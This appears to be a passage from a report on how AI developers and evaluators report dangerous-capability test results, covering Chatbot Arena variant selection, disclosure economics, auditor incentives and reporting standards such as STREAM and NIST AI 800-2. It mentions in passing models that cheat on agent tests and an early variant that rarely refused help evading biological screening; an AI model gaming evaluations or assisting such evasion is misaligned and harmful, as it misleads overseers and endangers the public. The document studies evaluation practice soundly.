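| 50 | 2.2 standard errors | 71% | 28% |

For a dangerous ability, the developer would prefer the lowest score, which averages 52.5% for ten variants. In the invented example at the start, that score would stay below the 65% threshold even with a ten-point safety margin. If all the variants answered the same questions, their scores would share part of the error, and choosing the lowest would reduce the reported score by less.

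When a developer reports the best score from several variants, that score's lead over the average is partly chance and partly real, since variants usually differ in quality and better ones tend to score higher. On average, the real share of the lead equals the true variance between variants divided by the total variance of their scores, the same ratio that sets the weight in partial pooling. If the true differences are as large as the chance errors, half of the lead is real. To estimate how much to subtract from the reported score, a reader needs to know how many variants the developer tested and how much they differed.

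#### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

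The researchers combined several datasets covering 2 million of these contests, 243 models and 42 providers. They found that the Arena let some developers test unreleased variants under false names and publish only the score of the one they released. Between January and March 2025, Meta privately tested at least 27 variants before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Meta's total was 43 when variants tested on a separate ranking for image tasks are included. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

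Singh and colleagues proved that, if scores contain any chance error, the best of several variants has a higher expected score than a single submission. Their simulated estimates of the gain are hard to reconcile. A summary in the paper gives about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty.

They then tried it on the real leaderboard. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

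LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the variance in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to the Arena. By its own analysis, 50 private tests and 3,000 votes would add only about 11 points, and the gain would disappear as new visitors voted. It also says that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

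LMArena is right that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. The published intervals imply that chance alone would produce a gap of 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But the overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that picks the higher score benefits from this kind of chance variation. The gap between the two larger models is harder to explain by chance, so at least some of the gain from private testing probably comes from choosing a better model. LMArena considers that a benefit to everyone.

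The fewer votes each variant gets, the larger the gain from luck. The best of 50 variants would gain LMArena's figure of 11 points if each score had a standard error of about 5 points. The identical copies had standard errors of about 11 points, which would make the gain about 25 points. New votes shrink the gain, but news coverage and customers' first impressions come at launch, when the score still depends mostly on the early votes.

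In an earlier reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The blogger Willison objected that a developer can still test dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest. LMArena later said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in.

Singh and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say they began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than its rivals' models. LMArena has an interest too, because it needs developers to keep submitting models. Neither interest makes the calculations wrong, but both are reasons to prefer the raw votes to either side's summary.

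### What silence tells a reader

If a developer leaves a figure out, a reader might assume the figure is bad, and economists have studied when that assumption is right. Suppose a developer's result is a whole number from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), all equally likely, and the developer can either publish the result with proof or stay silent. If every developer stayed silent, readers would guess 3, so developers with a 4 or 5 would do better to publish. Silence would then mean 1, 2 or 3, readers would guess 2, and developers with a 3 would publish. The guess would then fall to 1.5, and developers with a 2 would publish. Only developers with a 1 would have nothing to gain by publishing.

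Economists call this unravelling. Grossman and Milgrom each derived it in 1981. It requires that disclosure cost nothing and that readers know the sender has the information (*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, 2026).

Dye showed in 1985 that senders can gain by withholding bad news if readers don't know whether they have any information. In the same example, suppose half of all developers never ran the test and can't prove it. A silent developer may have no result, so readers are less suspicious, and their best guess for it is about 2.6. A developer with a 1 or a 2 therefore gains by staying silent, while a developer with a 3 still publishes.

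Developers can also hide part of their evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) analyses a case in which a trader can drop the weak early part of a record and pretend the record is shorter. Similarly, a developer that tested a model under six set-ups could report two and let readers think it had tried no others.

Unravelling also fails when disclosure is costly, as Jovanovic and Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s. If publishing costs slightly more than one point, a developer with a 2 is better off staying silent, even if readers then take it for a 1. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), a study of company managers' forecasts, finds evidence of such costs. Managers withhold sufficiently bad news even though investors treat silence as a bad sign, and the estimated costs are high on average and vary widely. Managers still publish a good deal of bad news, which some classical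 models can't explain.

Readers may also fail to draw the right conclusion. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), 324 people played almost exactly the game above for 45 rounds. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, and the other guessed the number. Revealing was free, lying was impossible, and the guesser knew that the other player had seen the number, so in theory everyone with a 2 or more should have revealed it. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 did. Most players with a 2 kept quiet and benefited, because guessers overestimated hidden numbers.

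Guessers kept making the same mistake even when they had played both roles or were told late in the experiment how often players revealed each number. Players behaved as predicted only when they learned the true number after every round. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, likewise conclude that unravelling often doesn't happen outside the laboratory.

#### Missing intervals and missing tests

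OpenAI and Anthropic published scores on the virology test in 2025 without labelled confidence intervals. Neither Dye's explanation nor high costs fits this case well, because readers knew the companies had run the test and a simple interval takes one line of arithmetic. Habit is a more likely reason, since readers can't infer anything from a missing interval if hardly anyone prints them. Another is that readers are too trusting when intervals are missing. They almost never learn a model's true ability, so they don't get the feedback that corrected the players in the experiment.

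A missing interval does little harm if the report gives the number of independent questions, because readers can calculate the interval themselves. If the report omits that number too, readers should suspect that the test was small.

Missing sensitivity tests are harder to interpret. A developer that reports no result with the safeguards off may have disliked what the test showed, or may never have run it. These tests take time and computing power, so both of the economists' explanations apply. Jin and colleagues mention two further motives from earlier theory. A seller may avoid collecting information so that nobody can ask for it, and may withhold good news because disclosing it would make later silence harder to explain. If a developer publishes a full sensitivity table once, it will have to explain any later report that lacks one.

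### The interests of assessing bodies

Outside evaluators usually need the developer's permission to test a model before release, and some need its money. SecureBio, for example, publishes its rules for such work. It asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money from others, and discloses which companies pay. It never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers see its reports in advance and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio thinks its access was too limited, it says so publicly.

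These rules prevent the crudest kind of influence, but an evaluator that wants to be invited back could still soften a judgment without any pressure from the developer. That worry is weaker for SecureBio, which published the finding, described earlier, that an early model variant rarely refused to help with evading biological screening. An evaluator that relies on grants for reducing a particular risk has the opposite temptation, since its funding depends on the risk seeming serious.

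Paid certifiers may also prefer a system that reveals less. In the model in *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), the most profitable design for the certifier leaves some sellers uninformed about their own quality. Buyers then can't tell these sellers from those hiding bad results, so only part of the information reaches the market. A regulator that wanted transparency would choose a less precise test that more sellers would take.

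#### Blame and national interest

Government bodies have less reason to please a developer, but they usually get more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one. If an institute approves a model that later helps someone commit an atrocity, the victims are visible and legislators will ask who approved it. If it delays a safe model that would have sped up medical research, the people who would have benefited will probably never know that the delay harmed them.

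Incentives can change whether a model is released. Suppose the public loses 10 units of benefit if a safe model is delayed and suffers 99 units of harm if a dangerous one is released. Under the decision rule, release serves the public best when the probability of danger is below 10/109, or about 9%, so a model with a 5% probability of danger should be released. An official who feels the full blame for harm but only a hundredth of the loss from delay has a threshold of 0.1/99.1, or about 0.1%, and would hold that model back. A hasty developer can depart from the public interest in the opposite direction.

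National interest can bias a government institute's results for or against a model. If a government wants its own companies to win customers abroad, or wants its intelligence agencies to have early use of a model's hacking ability, its institute may go easy on domestic models or look harder for faults in foreign ones. Outsiders could check for this by comparing the institute's results with those from another country's institute that tested the same models under the same conditions.

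Institutes may also favour recommendations that enlarge their own role. ISED suggests that impartial third parties should keep unpublished test questions, and names the members of the international network of government institutes among the suitable ones. The advice is part of a series by that network's members. The proposal may still be right, but readers should know that the network's members would benefit from it.

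### The Gujarat auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually strong evidence of what happens when companies choose and pay their own assessors. Since 1996, its most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement over two years with all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions.

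The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories in each region for a package of four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeated ones.

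The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the technical agencies made the same unannounced visits to a random sample of these factories too, to measure actual conditions.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit, while the true levels were usually higher. In 29% of cases, they reported a factory as within the limit when it wasn't. Under the new system, such false passes fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so a change in who did the audits doesn't explain the result. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

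Gujarat already had rules against conflicts of interest. An auditing firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, each team had to be recertified every two years, and the regulator could ban a firm for false reports. Yet audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the study, reports that the regulator decided to change its rules in response.

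Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most, though other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that the findings may not carry over to other industries. A second agency can repeat a pollution reading with standard equipment, but two competent teams may get different scores from the same AI model because they elicit its abilities differently. AI also has far fewer developers and qualified evaluators than Gujarat had factories and auditors. The experiment shows how badly a system can fail when assessors depend on the companies they assess, even with strict rules on paper, but it doesn't estimate how often AI evaluators skew their results.

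### The pull towards a single number

Assessing bodies with no stake in the result can still overstate how much they know. Manski calls this temptation the "lure of incredible certitude", and his main example is the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what proposed laws would cost. In 2010, the CBO and a congressional tax committee predicted that the health-care reforms known as Obamacare would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In a 2017 letter, they predicted that a bill to repeal part of those reforms would save $337 billion. They acknowledged in the letter that people's reactions were hard to predict, but they gave no range.

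*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) gives some reasons for the practice. A former director of the office told Manski that Congress would be very unhappy with uncertain predictions. A well-known econometrician told him that clients won't accept a range in place of a number. In the 1960s, the economist Oskar Morgenstern suggested that statistical agencies defended their figures too strongly because doubts could cost them funding.

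The Congressional Budget Office still gives a specific amount instead of a range when it estimates the cost of legislation, according to Criminal Law Library Blog's *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation* (2025). *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* finds that British official statistics also rarely display their uncertainty prominently, although the Bank of England has set a strong example.

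A body that assesses AI would face similar pressure. A minister deciding whether to restrict a model wants to know whether it is dangerous, and an institute that answers "between 2% and 30%" may fear that the minister will ask somebody else next time. Manski also describes a subtler way to appear certain: researchers who can't estimate the quantity that matters report a precise estimate of a different one. An evaluator would do this if it gave a narrow interval for accuracy on 100 fixed questions when the minister had asked about real attacks.

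Manski considers several defences of false certainty. He finds only weak evidence that the public can't cope with doubt, and thinks the argument that a shared number makes joint decisions easier applies only in limited contexts. He notes that climate scientists often work hard to quantify their uncertainty. He proposes that the budget office publish a low and a high estimate for each bill, along with a single figure if the law requires one.

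### The developers' side

Developers can reply that concern for their reputation keeps them honest. A company that hides a danger risks losing customers and staff if the truth comes out, and it also needs people to believe its next report. In the decision rule, reputation increases the developer's loss, *L*. If *L* rose from 4 units to 19, the developer's threshold would fall from 20% to 5%.

Reputation keeps developers honest only if the truth comes out soon enough to matter. Dranove and Jin observe that brands are rarely enough to guarantee quality, partly because customers often can't trace a failure to a defect in the product. A biologist who gets bad advice from a model can complain, but people may never learn that a model helped an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues point to established companies that misled the public despite having reputations to lose. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions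 tests, and Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

Liability similarly gives developers more reason to prevent harm, because they must pay for it. But it can also discourage candour. If a developer writes "we put the chance of serious misuse at 5%" and releases the model, a future plaintiff could use that statement as evidence against it. Jin and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which a drug company keeps quiet about possible health risks for fear of lawsuits. Holding developers liable for harm while protecting honest estimates would avoid some of this problem.

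A stronger argument is that developers know their models best. They can run thousands of tests, switch off any safeguard and read a model's private reasoning, while an outside evaluator may have only days. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 questions but its testing choices bias the score by 3 points, while an unbiased outsider has time for only 100 questions. If the model's true score is 60%, the developer's typical error is √(1.5² + 3²), or about 3.4 points, and the outsider's is 4.9. The developer's score is closer to the truth on average, but readers don't know the size of the bias, and asking more questions won't reduce it. This is a better reason to give outside evaluators more access than to do without them.

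Developers also fear that others will misuse a candid report. If one company publishes "60%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 69%" and its rival publishes "60%", the more careful company may look less sure of its own product. A newspaper could report that the model "may score as high as 69%" on a test of weapons knowledge, and a rival's sales staff could repeat that claim. Some details would also help attackers. Evaluators share part of this worry. SecureBio, for example, publishes its own reports partly so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

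A developer can reasonably fear that reporting uncertainty intervals will put it at a disadvantage against rivals that report none. This explains why a well-meaning developer might leave them out, but it is a much weaker defence of every developer doing so, because the disadvantage disappears once rivals report intervals too.

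## Setting a reporting standard

A common standard would remove the disadvantage of being the only developer to report uncertainty intervals, and would help readers notice important omissions. Medical journals have used such standards since the 1990s. For AI, there are several voluntary proposals and a few laws, most of which do not address statistical uncertainty.

### The 28 criteria of STREAM

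McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 of STREAM, a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, in August 2025. The three lead authors each drafted a list, building on an earlier checklist by one of the team, and then merged their drafts. They revised the merged list after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They had five people grade two recent model reports with a near-final version, and clarified the wording in response. Version 1 was still current in October 2025, when Reed and colleagues compared three companies' reports with it.

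| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the developer should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The feared misuse, and the scores that would rule the ability in or out |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | The mean or maximum, its uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
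| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and who disagreed |

Each criterion has a "minimum" and a "full credit" level. A grader gives 1 point if the report contains the whole minimum and all or most of the rest, 0.5 if it contains only the minimum, and 0 otherwise. A report can earn half the points by meeting every minimum and nothing more, or by fully meeting half the criteria and ignoring the rest. It could therefore score 50% without including any measure of uncertainty, so readers need the grade for each criterion as well as the total.

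#### Uncertainty measures

A developer can meet the minimum on "uncertainty measures" by giving a standard error, or a confidence interval with its confidence level. Full credit also requires the number of runs and clear labels. The developer chooses the measure, and McCaslin and colleagues encourage developers to explain the choice only if it is unusual.

This freedom means that two very different intervals could both earn full credit. Suppose a developer asks 100 questions ten times each, the model averages 60%, and the variances are those in Miller's earlier example. An interval that accounts only for variation in the model's answers runs from about 57.5% to 62.5%. One that also accounts for variation in the questions runs from about 54% to 66%. If the capability threshold is 65%, only the narrower interval suggests that the model is safely below it.

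One of STREAM's model answers gives a mean of 47.3% from ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. This interval seems to reflect only variation between runs. Another model answer gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points for the same mean. If that is the spread between runs, an interval over runs alone would extend 1.96 × 8.2/√10, or about 5.1 points, on either side of the mean, close to the 5.2 points reported. The criterion should also ask developers to state which sources of variation the interval includes.

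#### Other conditions and other analyses

The criterion on "alternative testing conditions" covers changes such as switching safeguards off or giving the model more tools. In the example answer, extra software around the model raises the score from 47.3% to 52.6%. Adding a larger computing budget and counting the best of five attempts raises it to 63.7%. A developer that ran no such tests can still earn full credit by admitting this and explaining why.

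That is a sensible rule, since an open admission is more useful than silence, but it means that full marks don't show that anyone checked how sensitive the result is. The criterion also covers only the test's set-up, not the analysis that follows. A developer wouldn't have to show what happens under a stricter rubric or a different rule for attempts where the model cheated, though such choices moved METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11 hours to more than 270.

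None of the 28 criteria requires results to be broken down by topic, language or type of user. A developer whose model scored 80% on copying DNA and 25% on purifying proteins could report only the average of 60% and lose no points.

#### What would have changed the conclusion

The developer should also state "falsification" conditions, meaning the results that would have led it to a different conclusion. For full credit, it must state whether it registered them beforehand, either publicly or with a credible outside party. In the model answer, a developer gives five conditions to British and American government institutes in advance and agrees to raise its risk rating if at least three hold. One condition is that the model raises novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

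Such a condition is much better than none, but it is incomplete. Suppose two of ten novices succeed without the model and four of ten succeed with it. The observed gain of 20 points is below the limit, but an interval built from the two Wilson intervals runs from about −19 to +52 points. As with any claim that a capability is absent, the developer should compare the limit with the upper end of the interval.

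#### Disagreements

The last criterion covers "notable uncertainties or disagreements" in interpreting the results. A developer must state whether there were any, and earns full credit by summarising them and explaining how it dealt with them. In the model answer, three of eight staff members dispute the rating. An outside panel backs the majority two to one, and the company keeps the rating but schedules its next evaluation earlier.

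This is the main place in STREAM for epistemic uncertainty, and it doesn't call for numbers. A reader of the example answer learns that some staff wanted a higher rating, but not whether they thought the danger was twice or a hundred times as likely as their colleagues did.

### Good reports of bad tests

STREAM grades the report of a test, and readers must judge the quality of the test themselves. A developer could run ten badly written questions once and still get full marks by describing this openly. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the grade to judge whether a model is safe.

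The standard covers reporting rather than test quality for practical reasons. Graders can usually agree on whether a report states the number of questions, while experts still disagree about how good a test of biological ability has to be. A quality standard would either be vague or require methods that are still changing. Open reporting also exposes weak tests to criticism if someone with the right knowledge reads the report.

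A headline that a company "scored 90% on transparency" could easily reassure a customer about safety, which a STREAM grade doesn't measure. Readers could also mistake a careful evaluation for a poor one, because a short write-up would get a low grade. Anyone who publishes STREAM grades should state beside them that they measure only the quality of reporting.

### What NIST and the international network recommend

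NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices, in January 2026. The draft is mainly for technical staff who test models, and its three parts cover choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March. The international network's guidance, published in July, still cited the January draft.

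The draft is more precise than STREAM about what an interval describes. Princeton University's comment explains that the draft separates randomness in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of test items. It also warns that the analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format. Evaluators should consider publishing results for each item alongside the average, and the draft lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice. Item-level results would let readers make the paired comparisons and corrections for grouped questions described earlier. The draft also asks evaluators to qualify their claims.

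The Princeton group wants the final version to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to recommend deliberately rewording the prompts. NIST's statistical models for separating the sources of variation are in a separate document, AI 800-3.

Canada's ministry, ISED, wrote the most direct advice on intervals for the network's series. It proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals" and defines these by how results might vary with a different set of similar questions. STREAM leaves this choice open, and ISED's definition gives the wider interval. ISED also asks evaluators to explain systematic errors, such as a grading model that misclassifies refusals, which these intervals don't include.

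The network has moved more slowly. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes a list of agreed practices and open questions from a December 2025 meeting in San Diego. The network's longer guidance, published in July 2026, covers only automated tests and leaves out the interpretation of results. It also excludes agent tests, attacks on safeguards and studies of human users, which provide much of the evidence about dangerous abilities.

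The guidance would still help with sensitivity, because it tells evaluators who adjust the prompts or the rubric during testing to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. If developers published that record, readers would see how many set-ups they had tried before settling on one. The guidance also tells evaluators to check an automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample.

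Templates may make this reporting easier. ISED points to one by CAISI, the centre at NIST that wrote AI 800-2, and warns that templates must stay flexible. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) have drafted other templates for NIST in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*.

### Three levels of disclosure

A developer can't publish everything about a test of a model's weapons knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the material into tiers by who may see it. The tiers reflect the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member companies.

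| Who may see it | What it includes |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, outline of the method, participants' background, an example task, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | The full threat scenario, detailed methods, detailed interpretation, techniques used to strengthen the model |
| Those responsible for the safeguards | Specific weaknesses of the model, training data, private test questions |

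Statistical power belongs in the public tier, as one of the limitations a report should acknowledge. The Forum does not list intervals separately, but publishing them poses little danger. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a score of 60% has an interval from 50% to 69%, or that the test had 100 questions. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to leave out statistical uncertainty.

Reporting heterogeneity is more sensitive, because a table with excellent results for one step of making a virus and poor results for the others would show an attacker where to use the model. The Forum accepts that some companies may withhold even the branch of biology they tested. A developer could show the full table to an assessing body and publish only how much the results vary between topics.

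The Forum and STREAM conflict mainly over elicitation. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues want the prompts, tools and computing limits in the model report. The Forum puts such techniques in the middle tier, though it admits that many experts disagree. As a compromise, it proposes publishing the effort spent on elicitation, such as the number of hours. A developer could satisfy both because STREAM gives credit for attested details.

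The Forum also lets the tier depend on the result. If a test shows a serious weakness, the company may keep the model's name or the finding private until it has fixed the problem. This protects the public from attackers but makes the public record look too reassuring. Suppose a company runs 20 tests and publishes all but the 4 with alarming results. Each published figure may be accurate, yet readers would think that no test had found a problem. The company could avoid this by stating that it ran 20 tests and withheld the results of 4. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness whenever a developer claims that a model lacks an ability, because that claim depends on complete evidence.

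### PRISMA and the record of medical checklists

A model report draws one conclusion from many studies, so it resembles a medical review more than a single experiment. The current version of PRISMA, the standard checklist for medical reviews, has 27 items and was published by Page, McKenzie and colleagues in 2021. Under PRISMA, reviewers should give the precision of every combined estimate, for example as a confidence interval, and a measure of heterogeneity. They should also describe how they looked for causes of heterogeneity, such as differences between groups of patients, and any sensitivity analyses they ran. They should report the results of *all* these analyses, so that they can't publish only the reassuring ones.

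One common measure of heterogeneity is I², the share of the variation between groups that chance doesn't explain. For *k* groups, the reviewer first calculates *Q*, the sum of each group's squared distance from the weighted average, divided by that group's sampling variance. If the groups were truly alike, *Q* would average about *k* − 1. The measure is then:

I² = (*Q* − (*k* − 1)) / *Q*

In the invented laboratory test, the three topics had scores of 80%, 50% and 25% on 50, 30 and 20 questions. The average weighted by precision is about 62%, *Q* is about 26.4, and I² is 24.4/26.4, or about 92%. A developer could report "60%, I² = 92%" to warn readers, without naming the topics, that the average hides large differences between them. I² is flawed because it rises as the test gets bigger, even if the differences stay the same. The range of topic scores is easier to interpret, and a developer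 could publish it where security permits.

#### Whether checklists improve reports

The evidence that checklists improve reporting is mixed. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 randomised trials. They compared journals that endorsed CONSORT, the reporting checklist for such trials, with journals that did not. Trials in the endorsing journals reported 25 of 27 items more completely, but the difference was statistically significant for only 5. Endorsing journals may also have had better editors, which could explain some of the difference.

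Experiments give clearer evidence on whether checklists improve reporting. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* either to the usual process or to one that also required authors to fill in ARRIVE, a checklist for reporting animal research. No paper in either group met the whole checklist, and the requirement clearly improved only one sub-item, on how the animals were kept. In a smaller trial with 92 manuscripts, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011) had an extra reviewer check some of them against the relevant checklist, and those papers improved somewhat more than the others.

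Asking authors to complete a form therefore seems to achieve little unless someone checks the paper against it. AI developers face even less pressure than medical authors, because a journal can reject a paper, whereas a company publishes its model report on its own website. McCaslin and colleagues consider the checklist the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019 perhaps the most successful in machine learning, but conferences, like journals, can reject papers.

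### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. The report must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and details that would threaten security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

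SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require developers to report a confidence interval, the number of questions or an alternative analysis. A court might have to decide whether reporting a precise score without its uncertainty is misleading, but a developer that honestly reported "60%" would have a strong defence. SB 53 also requires the larger developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account, so a final version of NIST's guidance could carry some legal weight.

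New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the procedure. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, and like that law, it sets no rule for reporting statistical uncertainty.

The European Union's code of practice comes nearest to demanding it. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A signatory sends its model report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, and publishes a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk. The report has to include the following:

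- a justification for accepting the risk, with the safety margins and the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model
- the results of relevant evaluations, how the developer scored them and elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across versions and settings
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation

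By requiring a comparison across settings, the code in effect requires some reporting of sensitivity. The assumptions about use are a form of epistemic uncertainty. The code also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, but it doesn't prescribe an interval for each score. A regulator could still ask for one by arguing that a result has no internal validity if chance might explain it.

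Therefore, none of these laws requires developers to publish the statistical uncertainty of a score. The European regulator can ask for more information than developers publish, but this does not help a hospital or an outside researcher.

### Rules that are hard to game and cheap to follow

A fixed rule, such as "print a 95% interval over questions", is easy to check and makes reports comparable. But it would fail for AISI's cyber range, which is a single item rather than a set of questions. ISED also warns that rigid rules encourage gaming. If developers can choose any method, however, they can pick whichever interval is narrowest. A default that allows explained exceptions would avoid most of both problems. Developers would use an interval over questions unless they gave a reason for using another, and would always name the target quantity, the method and what they held fixed.

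#### The cost for small developers

Some items in a standard take far more work or money to report than others. A developer already knows the number of questions, the number of runs and the model version, and can calculate an interval in seconds. Human comparisons are expensive. In one of STREAM's model answers, 15 experts each work up to eight hours at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. Writing the answers also takes time. Up to 23 criteria apply to each test, but the five on interpretation need only one answer for the whole report. A report on ten tests could therefore require up to 185 answers, though some details can be shared.

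Standards can reduce this burden while still requiring small companies to do the calculations. Under STREAM, the developer of a less advanced model may compare it with a leading model instead of with people. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this could hide a gradual rise in danger, because the comparison models keep getting more capable. California ties its heavier duties to revenue. IT-Online reports that the OECD has shortened its voluntary reporting framework for AI companies to encourage small and medium-sized firms to take part. A small company could also adapt METR's (2025) public-domain sample safety framework, which has sections on rigorous evaluations and the contents of model reports.

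Another way to save effort is to collect information that developers have already published. *Evaluation Cards* argues that checklists duplicate work and that developers have rarely adopted them. It identifies 730 recommendations in 52 papers on AI evaluation and presents software that fills in a common record from existing sources, so companies don't have to complete another form. This works for settings and scores, but the software can't recover analyses that nobody ran or disagreements that nobody recorded.

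#### Box-ticking

Some empty answers will pass any checklist. A developer could satisfy STREAM with every model release by writing "We ran no alternative tests because of time constraints". McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial compliance by replacing vague questions with concrete ones, for example by asking about the question writers' experience instead of how the developer built the test. Graders could also record whether a developer ran a test or only admitted that it did not, which would make it easy to spot a company that gave the same excuse in five consecutive reports.

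A standard should also require more detailed reporting when a release depends on the result. If the developer relies on a score to show that the model is below a capability threshold, it should report the interval, the main alternative analyses and the weakest safeguard condition. If it includes the score only for information, the number of questions and a simple interval are enough. STREAM already calls for developers to state how strong each test is as evidence, so the extra requirements could depend on that statement.

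### What to state with each kind of number

Studies of human users are where AI researchers most need reporting guidelines from other fields. STREAM version 1 doesn't fully cover these studies, and its appendix refers researchers to CONSORT and similar medical guidelines, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also cites. Some problems are specific to AI. For example, people in the control group can use a chatbot at home, and a confidence interval doesn't correct for this. If a fifth of them did so and got the full benefit, a true gain of 10 percentage points would appear as 8. Researchers should therefore report how they monitored participants, what training in AI tools they gave them, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

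The table separates the items in existing standards from those a fuller standard should add. Everything in the middle column is voluntary, including the items from the European code, although signing the code is one way to meet a legal duty.

| Kind of number | Existing standards already ask for | A fuller standard should add |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Number of questions and runs, an uncertainty measure, results under other set-ups or a statement that there are none (STREAM); an interval over similar questions (ISED) | Interval method, number of question groups, results by topic or their spread, effect of other rubrics and analyses |
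| Agent test | Number of tasks, tools, harness and computing limits (STREAM) | Attempts and successes for each task, an interval that allows for related tasks, the rule for cheating and its effect |
| Study of human users | People in each group, dropouts, the effect with its interval, which analyses were planned (CONSORT); recruitment, AI training and compliance (STREAM's provisional advice) | The largest acceptable gain, set in advance and compared with the interval's upper end; reasons for applying the result to newer models |
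| Risk estimate | Justification, assumptions about use, conditions under which the justification fails (EU code); notable disagreements (STREAM) | A range for each input, whether the "best estimate" is a mean, median or mode, the effect of correlated errors, each expert's range, a separate rating of confidence |

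## Checking what is reported

A reporting standard achieves little unless someone checks the reports, and what checkers can find depends on their access. Anyone can check the arithmetic in a published report, but finding a test that the developer ran but didn't report may require access to the developer's internal records.

### From the report alone

Suppose a developer reports a score of 70%, "plus or minus 2 points", from 100 independent questions, each scored right or wrong. The standard error for one run is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, so the 95% interval should be about plus or minus 9 points. An interval of plus or minus 2 points would require about 2,000 questions. The published interval must therefore describe something other than the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

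The reported interval may describe variation between runs. If the developer ran the test ten times and the within-question variance was 0.1, the interval for accuracy on these 100 questions would be ±1.96 × √(0.1/1,000), or about ±2 points. But at 70% accuracy, the total variance of a single answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.11 between questions. For accuracy on similar questions, the interval is therefore ±1.96 × √((0.11 + 0.1/10)/100), or about ±7 points, compared with ±9 points from a single run.

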